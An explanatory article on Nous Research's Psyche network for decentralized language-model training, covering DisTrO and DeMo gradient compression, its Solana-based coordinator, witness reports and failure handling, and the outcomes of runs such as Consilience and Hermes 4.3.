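# Psyche Network: how Nous Research's decentralized training system coordinates, survives failures and checks its nodes

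## What Psyche is and what its nodes send each other

Psyche is open-source software for training language models on computers in different places, connected only by the ordinary internet. The AI company Nous Research develops it, mostly in the programming language Rust. Psyche's documentation describes a protocol in which many independent clients train one model together, each doing a small part of the work. A client is a machine with a GPU (the kind of chip that does the training arithmetic), or a group of GPUs acting as one. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of members and the state of the run, while clients send training results directly to each other.

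### Why ordinary training needs fast cables

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. At each training step, the model predicts a batch of text, and a formula calculates the loss, a score of how wrong the predictions were. The computer then calculates the gradient, which has one number per parameter showing how a small change to that parameter would raise or lower the loss. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Most optimizers also keep momentum, a running total of past gradients in which older ones count less, to smooth out the noise of single batches. Nous Research compares its own work with AdamW, a well-known optimizer.

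When many GPUs train one model, the simplest arrangement is to give each GPU a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. At each step, the GPUs average their gradients, an operation called all-reduce, and apply the same update to every copy. Averaging the gradients means moving as many numbers as the model has parameters. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma, 2024) reports 2.4 GB of traffic per GPU per step for a model with 1.18 billion parameters.

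Special cables inside a data centre can carry that, but home connections are too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, sending 2.4 GB takes more than five minutes, and a run has tens of thousands of steps. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI estimates eight days per update and about 5,000 years for the whole run.

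One remedy is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Epoch AI discusses at length, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before the machines synchronize. Nous Research chose the other remedy, in which clients exchange a very small amount of data after every step. SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025) wrongly describes Psyche's nodes as training independently "instead of coordinating at every step", a description that fits DiLoCo.

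### From gradient to DisTrO result

The small thing is a DisTrO result. DisTrO (for "Distributed Training Over-the-Internet") is Nous Research's family of optimizers, and DeMo ("Decoupled Momentum") is the published algorithm it grew from. In DeMo, one step runs like this:

1. Each client computes a gradient *g* on its own share of the data and averages it with nobody.
2. It adds the gradient to its own momentum: *m* ← *βm* + *g*, where *β* is a number just below 1 that makes old gradients fade.
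3. It cuts the momentum into blocks, for example 64 by 64 numbers, and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block.
4. It keeps the *k* largest components of each block and sends the other clients their positions and values.
5. It subtracts what it has sent from its momentum: *m* ← *m* − *q*, where *q* is the sent part, turned back into ordinary numbers.
6. It gathers everyone's components, averages the values wherever several clients picked the same position, and inverts the transform. The outcome is *Q*<sub>t</sub>, and the parameters *w* change by *w*<sub>t+1</sub> = *w*<sub>t</sub> − *ηQ*<sub>t</sub>, where *η* is the learning rate, the size of the step.

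The discrete cosine transform in step 3 rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of fixed wave patterns, from slow and smooth to fast and jagged. A block of 4,096 numbers becomes 4,096 wave strengths, with no loss of information. If neighbouring numbers tend to resemble each other, a few waves carry most of the content and the sender can leave out the rest. Both sides know the wave patterns in advance, so the receiver can rebuild each wave from its position and strength.

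*Democratizing AI*, Nous Research's May 2025 post on Psyche's architecture, compares DeMo to JPEG, which compresses photographs with the same transform, and explains how they differ. JPEG always reduces the high-frequency waves most, because photographs rarely contain much of them. Doing that to a model's updates thousands of times in a row would bias the training, so DeMo selects the strongest components in each block, whatever their frequency.

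Clients transform the numbers before choosing which to send because each wave changes every parameter in its block, whereas sending the *k* largest raw numbers would change only a handful. In a revised version of the DeMo paper, Peng and colleagues found that training went clearly better with the transform than without it. Random patterns worked about as well as cosine waves, but a client has to generate them again at each step.

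The method depends on step 5. Whatever a client doesn't send stays in its momentum and keeps accumulating, so a weak but persistent component grows until it ranks among the *k* largest and the client sends it. Unlike JPEG, which discards information, this compression mostly delays it.

The original paper bases this on three conjectures about how momentum behaves. One is that the slow, noisy components matter for long-term learning, so an optimizer should keep them. Peng and colleagues had not proved any of them and wrote that "a large leap of faith was needed." The revised version adds a proof that DeMo converges under standard assumptions.

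Psyche's code also has a setting called `quantize_1bit`, which makes clients send only each component's position and sign (plus or minus), not its strength. Nous Research reports that this shrinks results by a further factor of more than three, and that the strengths carry practically no additional useful information. The version of DeMo in the published experiments already discards strengths at a later step, when it combines the results and then moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down. The post gives no training curves for the 1-bit option. Epoch AI, writing about 1-bit methods in general in December 2025, considered them still unproven at scale.

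### How large the saving is

Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* claims that DisTrO cuts bandwidth by 1,000 to 10,000 times in every step of a training run. In the company's published measurements, the runs that matched AdamW's final loss all cut traffic by less than 1,000 times. Two runs by Peng and colleagues with a 300-million-parameter model cut it by about 1,400 and 2,800 times, but both ended with a worse loss than AdamW.

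The DeMo paper has the most detailed measurements. Peng and colleagues trained the 1.18-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) with 64 H100 GPUs, once with AdamW and then with DeMo at various settings. With blocks of 64 by 64, and before any 1-bit compression, they got:

| Optimizer | Sent per GPU per step | Saving | Final loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,416.6 MB | – | 2.73 |
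| DeMo, *k* = 32 | 110.32 MB | 22 times | 2.63 |
| DeMo, *k* = 8 | 27.58 MB | 88 times | 2.64 |
| DeMo, *k* = 2 | 6.89 MB | 351 times | 2.71 |
| DeMo, *k* = 1 | 3.44 MB | 703 times | 2.76 |

At *k* = 32 a client keeps one component in 128, but traffic falls only 22-fold, largely because each value has to be sent with its position. A 350-fold saving with no loss of quality is still striking, but the comparison may have been unfair because the AdamW run used default settings. For the revised paper, the team tuned AdamW extensively on a 300-million-parameter model, and DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of updates, though it beat DiLoCo at comparable compression. Overall, DeMo seems to lose some quality per step but greatly reduce traffic.

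The larger claims come from an earlier document, *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO* (2024). Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs and measured an 857-fold reduction in the data received per step, from 74.4 GB to 86.8 MB, with a slightly better final loss. They thought reductions of 1,000 to 3,000 times were possible in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. The 10,000-fold figure applied only to post-training and fine-tuning, the shorter stages that adapt a finished model.

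Even the 857-fold figure overstates the saving, because its 74.4 GB baseline assumes that each GPU receives a full 2.4 GB gradient from each of the 31 others. Efficient all-reduce routines add gradients together along the way, so each GPU receives roughly two gradients' worth, under 5 GB. The method's 86.8 MB is about fifty times smaller than that.

Downloads are the weak side of the scheme in any case. A client can upload one small result, but it must fetch a result from every other client, so its download grows with the size of the network. With 64 separate clients at *k* = 8, each would have to download about 1.7 GB per step, not far short of a full gradient. The revised DeMo paper acknowledges the limitation and describes the method as meant for a small number of data centres, each acting as one large worker. That is some way from the picture that LambdaClass' *Lambda's new strategic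 partnership with Nous Research* paints, of individuals lending their gaming PCs. (LambdaClass is a software company that helps develop Psyche.)

Nous Research says DisTrO results grow more slowly than the model does, so it expects the problem to ease with scale. The DeMo measurements barely show this slower growth at fixed settings. The full gradient grew 3.8-fold from the 300-million-parameter model to the 1.18-billion-parameter model, and the *k* = 32 result grew 3.7-fold. A much bigger model would need a smaller *k* or bigger blocks to keep its traffic down.

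*Distributed AI Training at Global Scale*, from iroh, which supplies Psyche's networking software, reports that the required connection speed between machines fell from 10 gigabits per second to 1 in runs of 30 to 50 nodes. Link speed isn't the same quantity as bytes per step, but it gives a better idea of who can take part. A 1-gigabit connection is routine for a data centre but faster than many homes have.

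### Why the copies drift apart

Under DeMo, each client holds a different momentum by design. But if clients start from the same parameters and decode the same set of results, in theory they all make the same change and their copies of the parameters stay identical.

In practice, the clients' copies of the model differ very slightly. Computers round when they multiply and add, and two GPUs, even of the same type, may round differently or add in a different order. In ordinary training, the all-reduce gives every machine the same average. But each Psyche client decodes and combines the results itself, and Nous Research points out that the clients never average their full, uncompressed data. So nothing removes a small discrepancy once it appears. The discrepancy also feeds back into later updates, because the components a client picks next depend slightly on its own copy of the model.

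Nous Research regards the copies as the same for practical purposes, arguing that DisTrO would not work otherwise. This is reasonable, because an update computed on one copy would stop helping the others if they drifted far apart. But Nous Research gives no figure for the drift, which matters when someone wants to check a client's work by repeating it.

### Coordinator, clients and data provider

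Nous Research names three actors in a run, but Psyche does not divide its machines into training nodes, witness nodes and a head node.

**Clients** do all the training. A client may also serve as a witness for a step, reporting whose results reached it, and may have to upload a saved copy of the model. Besides trainer and witness, Nous Research lists a third role, recomputing other clients' work to catch cheats, but it has no working implementation yet. Each client needs enough memory to train the whole model. For the first Psyche run, which had 40 billion parameters, Nous Research considered a single DGX, Nvidia's eight-GPU server, a compact requirement.

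**The coordinator** is a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain and executed identically by all the computers that maintain the chain. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in identical copies and extend under fixed rules, so no single operator can rewrite it. Solana is a public blockchain. The coordinator does no training. It holds the member list and the state of the run, moves the run from phase to phase, and supplies the random numbers that decide which client trains on which data and which clients act as witnesses.

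**The data provider** supplies the training text. It can be a copy on each client's disk or a server that clients reach over the network.

Nous Research did not originally plan to use a blockchain, and SiliconANGLE reports that many of its researchers opposed the idea at first. The argument for it was that a blockchain can coordinate participants without a central operator and pay them for idle computing power, even if Nous Research doesn't know them. SiliconANGLE also reports a hope that the chain's audit trail will help expose poisoned data. That seems optimistic, since the training results never go on the chain.

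### From announcement to testnet

Nous Research dates the DisTrO report to 26 August 2024 and the DeMo paper to 29 November 2024. It announced Psyche in January 2025 and launched a testnet, or trial version of the network, on 14 May 2025.

The January announcement laid out two phases. The first is cooperative training, which starts with computing providers that Nous Research has screened and approved and moves "over time" to a network that anyone can join. The second adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and running finished models for users. A later Nous Research post, *The Next Phase of Psyche*, widens the range of models and adds fine-tuning. It describes runs that smart contracts coordinate "with no human intermediary", but it does not announce open admission. The documentation also states Psyche's central promise in the future tense, saying that it "will ensure"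 that a model stays coherent when the people training it have no reason to trust each other.

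## How the on-chain coordinator runs a training step

Psyche's coordinator stores a run's member list, current phase and metadata, along with the web address of the latest saved model. Any client can read this information from Solana, so machines in different countries all use the same record of which step the run has reached and which clients still belong to it. Nous Research designed Psyche to coordinate several runs at once this way.

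A smart contract on Solana runs only when someone sends a transaction that calls it. According to Helius, a company that makes tools for Solana developers, the transaction goes to the current leader, the computer whose turn it is to produce a block. The leader executes the transaction, which updates the chain's state, and passes the block on to the other validators, the computers that maintain the chain. So the coordinator moves a run to its next phase only when some participant has sent a transaction and the contract has found the conditions met. In its architecture post, Nous Research doesn't specify who sends that transaction.

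### What goes on the chain

Every validator has to receive and process the contents of every transaction, and the sender pays for it. That is acceptable for a member list, a change of phase or a witness proof (a witness's short report to the coordinator), but the training results are far too big. If each result were 27.58 MB, as in the DeMo experiment with *k* = 8, ten clients would produce 276 MB per step and 138 GB in 500 steps. The model is also large, with 40 billion parameters that take up 80 GB at two bytes each.

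Putting results on the chain would also slow training, because clients would have to wait for the chain to process each batch of results before using it. The training text and the parameters stay off the chain too. Small records do go on the chain, but Nous Research listed "Minimize on-chain transactions" among the goals of its testnet.

### The phases of an epoch

Psyche divides a run into epochs, blocks of perhaps 500 training steps, and clients join or leave between them. Nous Research wanted owners of GPUs to be able to leave on fairly short notice when better-paid work turned up, on the theory that this makes idle machines cheaper to recruit. Within an epoch, the run moves through these phases:

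| Phase | Condition | Next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for members | The minimum number of clients has connected | Warmup |
| Warmup | Clients have downloaded and loaded the model | Training |
| Warmup | A client disconnects and the number falls below the minimum | Waiting for members |
| Training | Clients have trained on their data and shared results | Witnessing |
| Witnessing | Enough witnesses have reported, enough clients remain and the epoch has steps left | Training (next step) |
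| Witnessing | Too few witnesses have reported, too few clients remain or the epoch is over | Cooldown |
| Cooldown | Certain clients have saved the model | Waiting for members |

During warmup, a new client can download the model from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, or get it from other clients. After each epoch, some clients upload a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's parameters, to Hugging Face and send its address to the coordinator. If the new client gets the parameters from other clients instead, it requests different layers from different machines so that no single machine has to send the whole model.

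The run pauses while newcomers download. Downloading 80 GB takes about 11 minutes even on a 1-gigabit connection, though Nous Research calls the pause brief. If each step takes ten seconds, a 500-step epoch lasts 83 minutes, and the pause adds about an eighth to that. Longer epochs would reduce the share of time lost to pauses, but people would have to wait longer to join or leave.

The architecture post contains no time limits for warmup or training. Some limit has to exist, or one client that never finished could hold up all the others. In its January 2025 announcement, Nous Research required only that hardware deliver its work "within a reasonable timeframe".

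### One step of an invented run

Suppose a run has ten clients, A to J, and requires at least eight. Each epoch has 500 steps, numbered 0 to 499. Each step uses 1,000 pieces of text, and each client takes ten seconds to process its share. Each result is about 28 MB, as in the DeMo example above. The other numbers are invented.

At step 200, the coordinator provides a random number, called a seed. Every client runs the same fixed procedure, such as a shuffle, on the seed and the member list, and gets the same result. For example, client C might train on texts 300 to 399, while B, F and I train and also serve as witnesses. Nobody has to hand out assignments, and anyone with the same inputs can later work out what C was supposed to train on.

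The seed also stops a dishonest client from choosing its own data or volunteering as a witness. How well this works depends on the seed's source. All validators must get the same result when they execute a smart contract, so the program has to derive its random number from data they all share. Anyone who can predict or influence that data can predict or influence the assignments. Nous Research doesn't describe the seed's source in its post.

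Client C now needs its hundred texts. It can read them from its own disk or fetch them from a server over HTTP or a plain TCP connection. Local copies get unwieldy in big runs. Nous Research planned Consilience, Psyche's first run, for 20 trillion tokens, which would fill 40 TB even at two bytes per token. A server saves clients from storing all that data, but if every client depends on the same one, its failure stops the run. Nous Research also says a server lets participants keep their data private, though this can only mean private from the public, since a client has to read the text it trains on.

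C computes its gradient, compresses it into a DisTrO result and announces that the result is ready. The announcement travels by iroh-gossip, part of the networking software Iroh. Each client passes it to a few neighbours, which pass it on to theirs, so C doesn't need a connection to every client. Iroh-gossip builds on two published protocols. HyParView maintains each machine's short list of neighbours and replaces any that disappear. PlumTree sends full messages along a tree of connections and uses the remaining connections to repair gaps.

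The announcement contains only metadata and a ticket with the result's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The other nine clients use the ticket to download the result through iroh-blobs, another part of Iroh. If the hash matches, they have exactly the file C announced, though C could still have put meaningless data in it. Each client downloads nine results, 248 MB in all, which takes two seconds on a 1-gigabit connection.

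Step 201 has already begun by then, and during it the clients serving as witnesses tell the coordinator which results from step 200 they received. The coordinator then applies the conditions in the table. If two clients have dropped out since the start of the epoch, eight remain and training continues. If a third drops out, the run enters cooldown, some of the remaining seven save the model, and the run waits for at least one more client to join.

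### How clients reach each other

The downloads in this example assume that any two clients can connect, which isn't always true on the internet. Many computers are behind a router that shares one public address among several devices (network address translation, or NAT), or a firewall that blocks uninvited messages. If both clients are behind one of these, neither can simply contact the other.

Iroh connects clients directly mainly through hole-punching. Two clients message each other at almost the same moment, and each outgoing message makes the sender's router or firewall briefly open a gap for replies, which lets the other client's message in. If this fails, a relay server passes the traffic between them. Nous Research puts the share of direct connections at around 90%, compared with 70% for libp2p, another networking library, and 60–70% for hole-punching in the file-sharing system BitTorrent.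 These appear to be general figures for the software, not measurements from a Psyche run. Ten clients form 45 pairs, so at a 90% rate four or five pairs would need a relay. In practice, the failures probably cluster around a few routers that make hole-punching difficult.

Clients address each other by public key instead of by internet address. Each client generates a private key and a matching 32-byte public key, which it uses as its NodeId. When two clients connect, each proves that it holds the private key for its NodeId, and they encrypt everything they send so that a relay can't read it. A client's NodeId stays the same when its internet address changes. Iroh can move an open connection to a new address, or between a direct route and a relay, without interrupting it.

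A NodeId identifies a returning client but gives no information about its owner, and one person can generate thousands of NodeIds. Psyche therefore needs something beyond Iroh to decide who may join a run.

### Training while the results are still in transit

In the original DeMo procedure, clients compute, exchange results, apply them and only then start the next step, so their GPUs sit idle during every exchange. Psyche overlaps the two activities, and clients train on the next step while they are still sharing results from the last one. Nous Research illustrates the schedule with a sequence of six steps:

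| Step | Result applied | Result generated | Results witnessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none (dummy report) |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | none | none (dummy report) |

A result generated in step *s* is witnessed in step *s* + 1 and applied in step *s* + 2. The last two steps generate no new results, so those still in transit have time to arrive before the sequence ends. If every epoch follows this pattern, 500 steps yield 498 sets of results, 0.4% fewer than if every step produced one, and the saved model includes all 498.

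If computing takes time *T* and communication takes time *C*, a step lasts *T* + *C* without overlap and roughly the larger of the two with it. In the invented run, overlap shortens a step from 12 seconds to 10. On 100-megabit connections, the downloads would take 20 seconds, so even with overlap a step would last 20 seconds and the GPUs would be idle for half of it.

Nous Research expects computing time to outgrow communication time as models get bigger, so that latency will "in theory" stop being a bottleneck. Adding clients has the opposite effect if the amount of text per step stays the same, because each client computes less and downloads more. If the invented run grew to 40 clients with the same 1,000 texts per step, each client would compute for 2.5 seconds but need 8.6 seconds to download 39 results, even on a 1-gigabit connection. To benefit from the extra machines, the run would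 need more text per step or smaller results.

The overlap worked in at least one substantial run. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes using Psyche to post-train a 36-billion-parameter model on 24 nodes, at an average of 144,000 tokens per second. All communication between clients happened during training and added no time, and the company reports throughput equivalent to centralized training. These nodes were in data centres, so the run is little evidence of how well the overlap would work over home connections.

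Because of the overlap, clients work with slightly outdated parameters. The update rule is still *w*<sub>t+1</sub> = *w*<sub>t</sub> − *ηQ*<sub>t</sub>, but *Q*<sub>t</sub> comes from gradients that the clients computed at *w*<sub>t−1</sub> instead of *w*<sub>t</sub>. (This assumes that a client applies the old result before it generates a new one, as the order of the table's columns suggests.) In the table, results 0 and 1 both come from the starting parameters, because clients haven't applied any results yet. Clients generate result 2 after applying result 0 but before applying result 1.

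A gradient becomes less accurate once the parameters have moved, so two successive updates can correct the same error and overshoot. One missing update should change the gradient very little when the learning rate is small, but more when the steps are large.

Nous Research's architecture post describes what overlap saves but doesn't measure how much the delay harms training. A direct test would be to train the same model twice with DisTrO, with and without overlap, and compare the losses. Nous Research did train Hermes 4.3 twice, once centrally with AdamW and once on Psyche with overlapped DisTrO, and the Psyche version scored better on a suite of tasks. Severe harm from the delay is therefore unlikely, at least in post-training. But the optimizer also changed between the two runs, so the result could hide a modest harm.

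### Who controls a run

Nous Research says smart contracts coordinate Psyche's runs "with no human intermediary". This fits the published design for what happens between steps, since nobody at the company has to announce the next step, assign the data or count the witness reports.

Nous Research itself chose Psyche's next training runs, which it announces in the same post: a series of experiments to find the best mix of training data, and a version of its Hermes 4 model built on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. The company also chose the datasets for the experiments.

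People also decided who could take part, at least at the start. For the first phase, Nous Research planned a whitelist of approved machines. In the company's forum thread *Doing a new 5090 build what are the odds we get to ...*, someone building a PC around a consumer graphics card got the reply "We are onboarding groups with 64 H100s for now on testnet", with smaller contributions to follow over time. Nous Research says that either "any participant" or "a subset of trusted actors" can train a model, which suggests that the design allows both open and restricted runs.

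Somebody must also set the minimum number of clients, the length of an epoch and the model to train. In plugyawn's *aftermath*, a modified copy of Psyche's code for research, the command that starts a local test run specifies the number of clients and a folder of settings, so whoever starts the run configures it. This is weak evidence about the contract on Solana, because the test uses a "centralized" version of the software.

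According to LambdaClass, training pauses automatically when too few clients or witnesses remain, with a copy of the model saved, and resumes once others join.

The published posts do not establish who can create, configure or manually pause a run in the contract, or edit the list of approved clients. Solana programs such as this contract are upgradeable by default, so whoever holds the upgrade key can replace the code until they give up that power. If Nous Research still holds the key for Psyche, it could rewrite the rules that are supposed to make an intermediary unnecessary. Outsiders can check this, because Nous Research links to the contract's address and Solana's records are public.

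## Witnesses, health checks and nodes that drop out

The coordinator never receives the training results, so it relies on witnesses to report which ones arrived. These reports are evidence only of delivery, because a file of random numbers can arrive just as a correctly computed result can. Nous Research, however, describes witnesses as checking the "liveness and correctness" of other clients.

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show whether its contents are correct. Galaxy Research, the research arm of a crypto company, therefore makes witnessing sound stronger than it is when it says each client publishes a hash "proving the work was done correctly". Galaxy also says the coordinator applies the approved updates to the model, but each client applies them to its own copy.

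### How a witness records deliveries

A witness proof contains a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set. The filter starts as a row of bits that are all 0. To add a result, the witness runs several hash functions on it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. Looking up a result means running the same functions on it and checking the bits at the positions they give. The witness probably added the result if all of those bits are 1, and never added it if any of them is 0.

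For example, in a filter with 16 bits and three hash functions, client C's result might set bits 2, 7 and 11, and client D's might set bits 4, 7 and 13. Client E's result would set bits 4, 11 and 14, but bit 14 is still 0, so E's result can't be in the filter. Client G's result would set bits 2, 4 and 13, which are already 1 because of C and D. The filter therefore shows G's result as received, which is a false positive if it never arrived. False negatives can't happen, because nothing changes a 1 back to a 0.

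The false-positive rate depends on the number of bits *m*, the number of hash functions *k* and the number of items *n*. (These letters have nothing to do with the *m* and *k* of DeMo.) One hash function misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/*m*. Adding *n* items takes *kn* hashes, so the bit is still 0 afterwards with probability (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>*kn*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*kn*/*m*</sup>. A missing item passes the check only if all *k* of its bits happen to be 1, which gives

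*p* ≈ (1 − e<sup>−*kn*/*m*</sup>)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 100 results, 1,024 bits and seven hash functions, about half the bits end up as 1 and *p* is about 0.7%. Seven functions give the lowest *p* for this number of results and bits. One function would give 9%, and twenty would give nearly 5% because they would set most of the bits to 1. Doubling the filter to 2,048 bits and using 14 functions would cut *p* to about 0.005%. These numbers are illustrative because Nous Research doesn't give Psyche's filter size in its architecture post.

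In Psyche, a false positive means that a result counts as delivered although it never reached the witness. At a rate of 0.7%, this would happen to about one missing result in 140. Adding witnesses wouldn't necessarily help, because two witnesses that received the same results and use the same hash functions have identical filters and make the same errors. One such error does little damage while it affects only a count, but the damage could grow if Psyche starts paying clients. Galaxy Research reports that the documentation outlines a points system for completed work, but that no training run had used it as of that report.

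### Why not a Merkle tree?

Nous Research accepts the false positives for the sake of efficiency, and names a Merkle tree as the "more definitive" alternative. To build one, a witness would hash every result, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one hash, called the root, remained. Changing any result changes the root. To prove that a particular result is in the tree, the witness supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recalculates the path up to the root. For 100 results, the proof needs seven hashes, or 224 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long.

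The root takes 32 bytes and the Bloom filter takes 128, but the root doesn't show which results are in the tree. To check all 100, the coordinator would need 100 separate proofs or the full list of hashes, which takes 3,200 bytes. Two witnesses that agree on 99 results and differ on one would also send completely different roots. With a Bloom filter, the coordinator can look up any result using only the 128 bytes it already has.

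A simpler option, which the post doesn't discuss, is for a witness to send one bit per client, 1 for "arrived" and 0 for "missing", since the coordinator already holds the member list. For 100 clients, this would take 100 bits and produce no false positives. A Bloom filter is worth its extra size only if the witness records something the coordinator has no list of, such as the hash of each result file. Nous Research doesn't specify what witnesses record.

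### When too few witnesses report

Each step needs a minimum number of witness reports, called a quorum. Without it the run goes into cooldown, even if every client is healthy. Nous Research's post doesn't give the number, but it greatly affects how often a run is interrupted. In the invented run, clients B, F and I were the witnesses for one step. Suppose each witness has a 0.1% chance of failing to report in any given step, independently of the others. If the coordinator required all three reports, 78% of 500-step epochs would end early. If it required two, only 0.15% would. A quorum of one would interrupt the run even less often, but the run would then depend on one client's report of what arrived.

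The post also doesn't specify what clients do when only some of them receive a result. If five clients apply C's result and four don't, their copies of the model differ by a whole result, far more than the rounding differences that occur anyway. So the clients need a common rule about which results to include. Witness reports would be an obvious basis for that rule, since every client can read them on the chain.

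### Planned departures and crashes

Clients are supposed to wait until the end of an epoch to leave. By then the last results have arrived and some clients are about to save the model, so the run loses computing power but no work. If a client disappears in the middle of an epoch, the others can detect only that its results have stopped coming, not whether it lost power, lost its connection or left for a better-paid job.

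Psyche's clients run health checks on each other to detect nodes that drop out. In most software, a supervisor does this by messaging each machine to see if it answers. A Psyche client that receives no data from another client reports this to the coordinator, which removes a node once enough clients have reported it. Requiring several reports protects a client that has trouble reaching only one or two others, perhaps because of a router problem. It also stops a single hostile client from removing a competitor, though a large enough group still could. Nous Research doesn't say how many reports are required.

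Suppose client C loses power at step 230 of the invented run, and the coordinator takes three steps to remove it. During those steps, the other nine clients train on 900 texts per step instead of 1,000, and C's 300 texts go unused. Nous Research says the removed node gets no more data and that clients will train on its lost share again. Training continues because the run needs at least eight clients and nine remain. If each step still covers 1,000 texts, each client now processes about 111, and a step takes about 11 seconds instead of 10.

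Retraining doesn't recover the weaker components that C had accumulated in its DeMo momentum but not yet sent. No other client has a copy, so they are lost when C drops out. Nous Research doesn't measure the effect, which is probably small when one client in ten crashes and larger when clients frequently join and leave.

At step 310, the building that houses G and J loses its internet connection. Seven clients remain, one fewer than the run needs, so it enters cooldown about 190 steps early. The run loses little training, at most the results still in transit. If all the clients had crashed at once, the run would have gone back to the checkpoint from the end of the previous epoch and lost almost an hour of work.

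The main danger here is that clients in the same building fail together. If each of the ten clients crashed independently once a month, three would crash in the same 83-minute epoch about once in a million epochs. A single power cut or network failure is far more likely to stop three at once.

Psyche pauses a run because, according to Nous Research, an epoch with too few nodes probably won't finish in a reasonable time. But pausing isn't always quicker. At 14 seconds per step, the seven surviving nodes could have finished the remaining 190 steps in about 45 minutes. Uploading an 80 GB checkpoint and downloading it again takes 22 minutes on 1-gigabit connections, and the run still has to do those 190 steps afterward. Pausing makes more sense when many clients have left or when replacements are already waiting.

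The training run for Covenant-72B, a rival project's model, always had slightly more active participants than it used in each round, so a spare could quickly replace one that dropped out (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). This wasted some work, but the run didn't have to stop. Fewer machines still took part than planned, and the team had to extend its learning-rate schedule to reach the intended amount of training.

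### Two sources for the model

A new client can download the parameters from Hugging Face or from other clients. Hugging Face is more convenient, but it is one company's website, so a run that relied on it alone would stop whenever the site was down or removed the files. Downloading from other clients avoids this but uses their upload capacity. If three new clients each download 80 GB from seven existing ones, and everyone has a 1-gigabit connection, the transfer takes 11 minutes, limited by the new clients' download speed. If the seven can each upload at only 100 megabits per second, it takes about 46 minutes.

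The two routes also give slightly different models. A newcomer that collects layers from different clients gets a mixture of copies that have drifted apart, which does no harm if the drift is as small as Nous Research believes.

### What happened in real runs

Nous Research first tested the software on a model with 15 billion parameters, in a run that Galaxy Research dates to December 2024. The run lasted more than 11,000 steps and used machines from Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster. Nous Research added nodes along the way and reports that training sped up and remained stable. It also claims "zero impact from individual node failures", but doesn't say how many nodes failed, so we can't judge how strong this evidence is. The test also provides little evidence about the coordinator on Solana, because Nous Research still described the on-chain components as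 something it would build in its announcement the following month.

The same information is missing for Hermes 4.3, the 36-billion-parameter model that Nous Research post-trained on 24 Psyche nodes. Nous Research says the run was stable throughout but doesn't give the number of crashes, removals or early cooldowns. The nodes were also in data centres, where power and connections are far more reliable than in homes. If none of them crashed, the run didn't test the health checks.

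Hermes 4.3 is a more informative test of training quality, because the Psyche version outscored the centrally trained one. But the two runs differed in how they divided work among GPUs as well as in the optimizer. The central run spread the model's parameters over many GPUs, which fetched them from each other as needed (fully sharded data parallelism), while the Psyche run split the arithmetic inside each layer among GPUs (tensor parallelism). Both methods should give the same answer apart from rounding, so the optimizer is the likelier cause of any real difference. The gap could also be luck, since there was only one run of each kind. Nous Research mentions similar results from earlier runs but doesn't give them in the post.

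A patient reader could probably work out some of the missing failure counts from Solana's public records by finding when the member list shrank and which epochs ended early.

### How far Consilience got

The big test was Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters. Nous Research planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens, mostly web text, with about a trillion tokens of code. The run started in May 2025 and stopped long before reaching that total. Nous Research wrote in the post announcing the change of plan that it was moving "from provability to performance", and gave no token count.

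The best available figure is 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan, which Lidin and colleagues list for a Consilience checkpoint they tested. The Psyche Foundation's Hugging Face page has three repositories for the trained 40-billion-parameter model, and that checkpoint's was the last to be updated, on 14 August. A rough calculation supports the figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 1.2 trillion tokens would take 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is within Epoch AI's range of 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> for the largest decentralized pre-training runs, including Consilience. The top of that range would correspond to only 2.5 trillion tokens.

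If Consilience processed those 1.2 trillion tokens between mid-May and mid-August, it averaged about 150,000 tokens per second. At that speed, the full 20 trillion would have taken more than four years. Nous Research would have needed many more machines to finish the run in a reasonable time.

Galaxy Research reports that the run also had a handful of loss spikes, moments when the model's predictions suddenly got worse. Witnesses and health checks can't detect this problem, since all the clients may have been present and delivering results on time when it happened. Although smart contracts were coordinating the run, people stepped in at least once to rescue it. The team went back to the last healthy checkpoint and added a safeguard from OLMo, a family of open language models, that skips any update whose loss or gradient size is several standard deviations from the average.

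The resulting model, Consilience, scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks in a comparison by Lidin and colleagues. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet on a trillion tokens, has a quarter as many parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, Consilience got 24.2%, no better than guessing, and INTELLECT-1 got 32.7%.

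That is a poor result for so much computing, but it doesn't show that DisTrO was at fault. Nous Research had avoided datasets aimed at benchmark scores, and planned to release the model first without annealing, a final stage of training on selected data that usually raises scores. The model was also abandoned at 6% of its planned training, so it missed the benefit of the late steps with a low learning rate. Lidin and colleagues work on a competing system, though they tested all the models with the same procedure. To separate these causes, someone would have to train the same model centrally on the same 1.2 trillion tokens.

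Covenant-72B has surpassed the size record that Nous Research claimed for Consilience. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb took about 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience.

### Psyche in 2026

After Consilience, Nous Research turned to smaller experiments. By autumn 2025, the Psyche Foundation's page listed six models with about 4 billion parameters. Their names match different mixtures of training data, such as educational web pages with and without code, which fits the series of data experiments Nous Research had announced.

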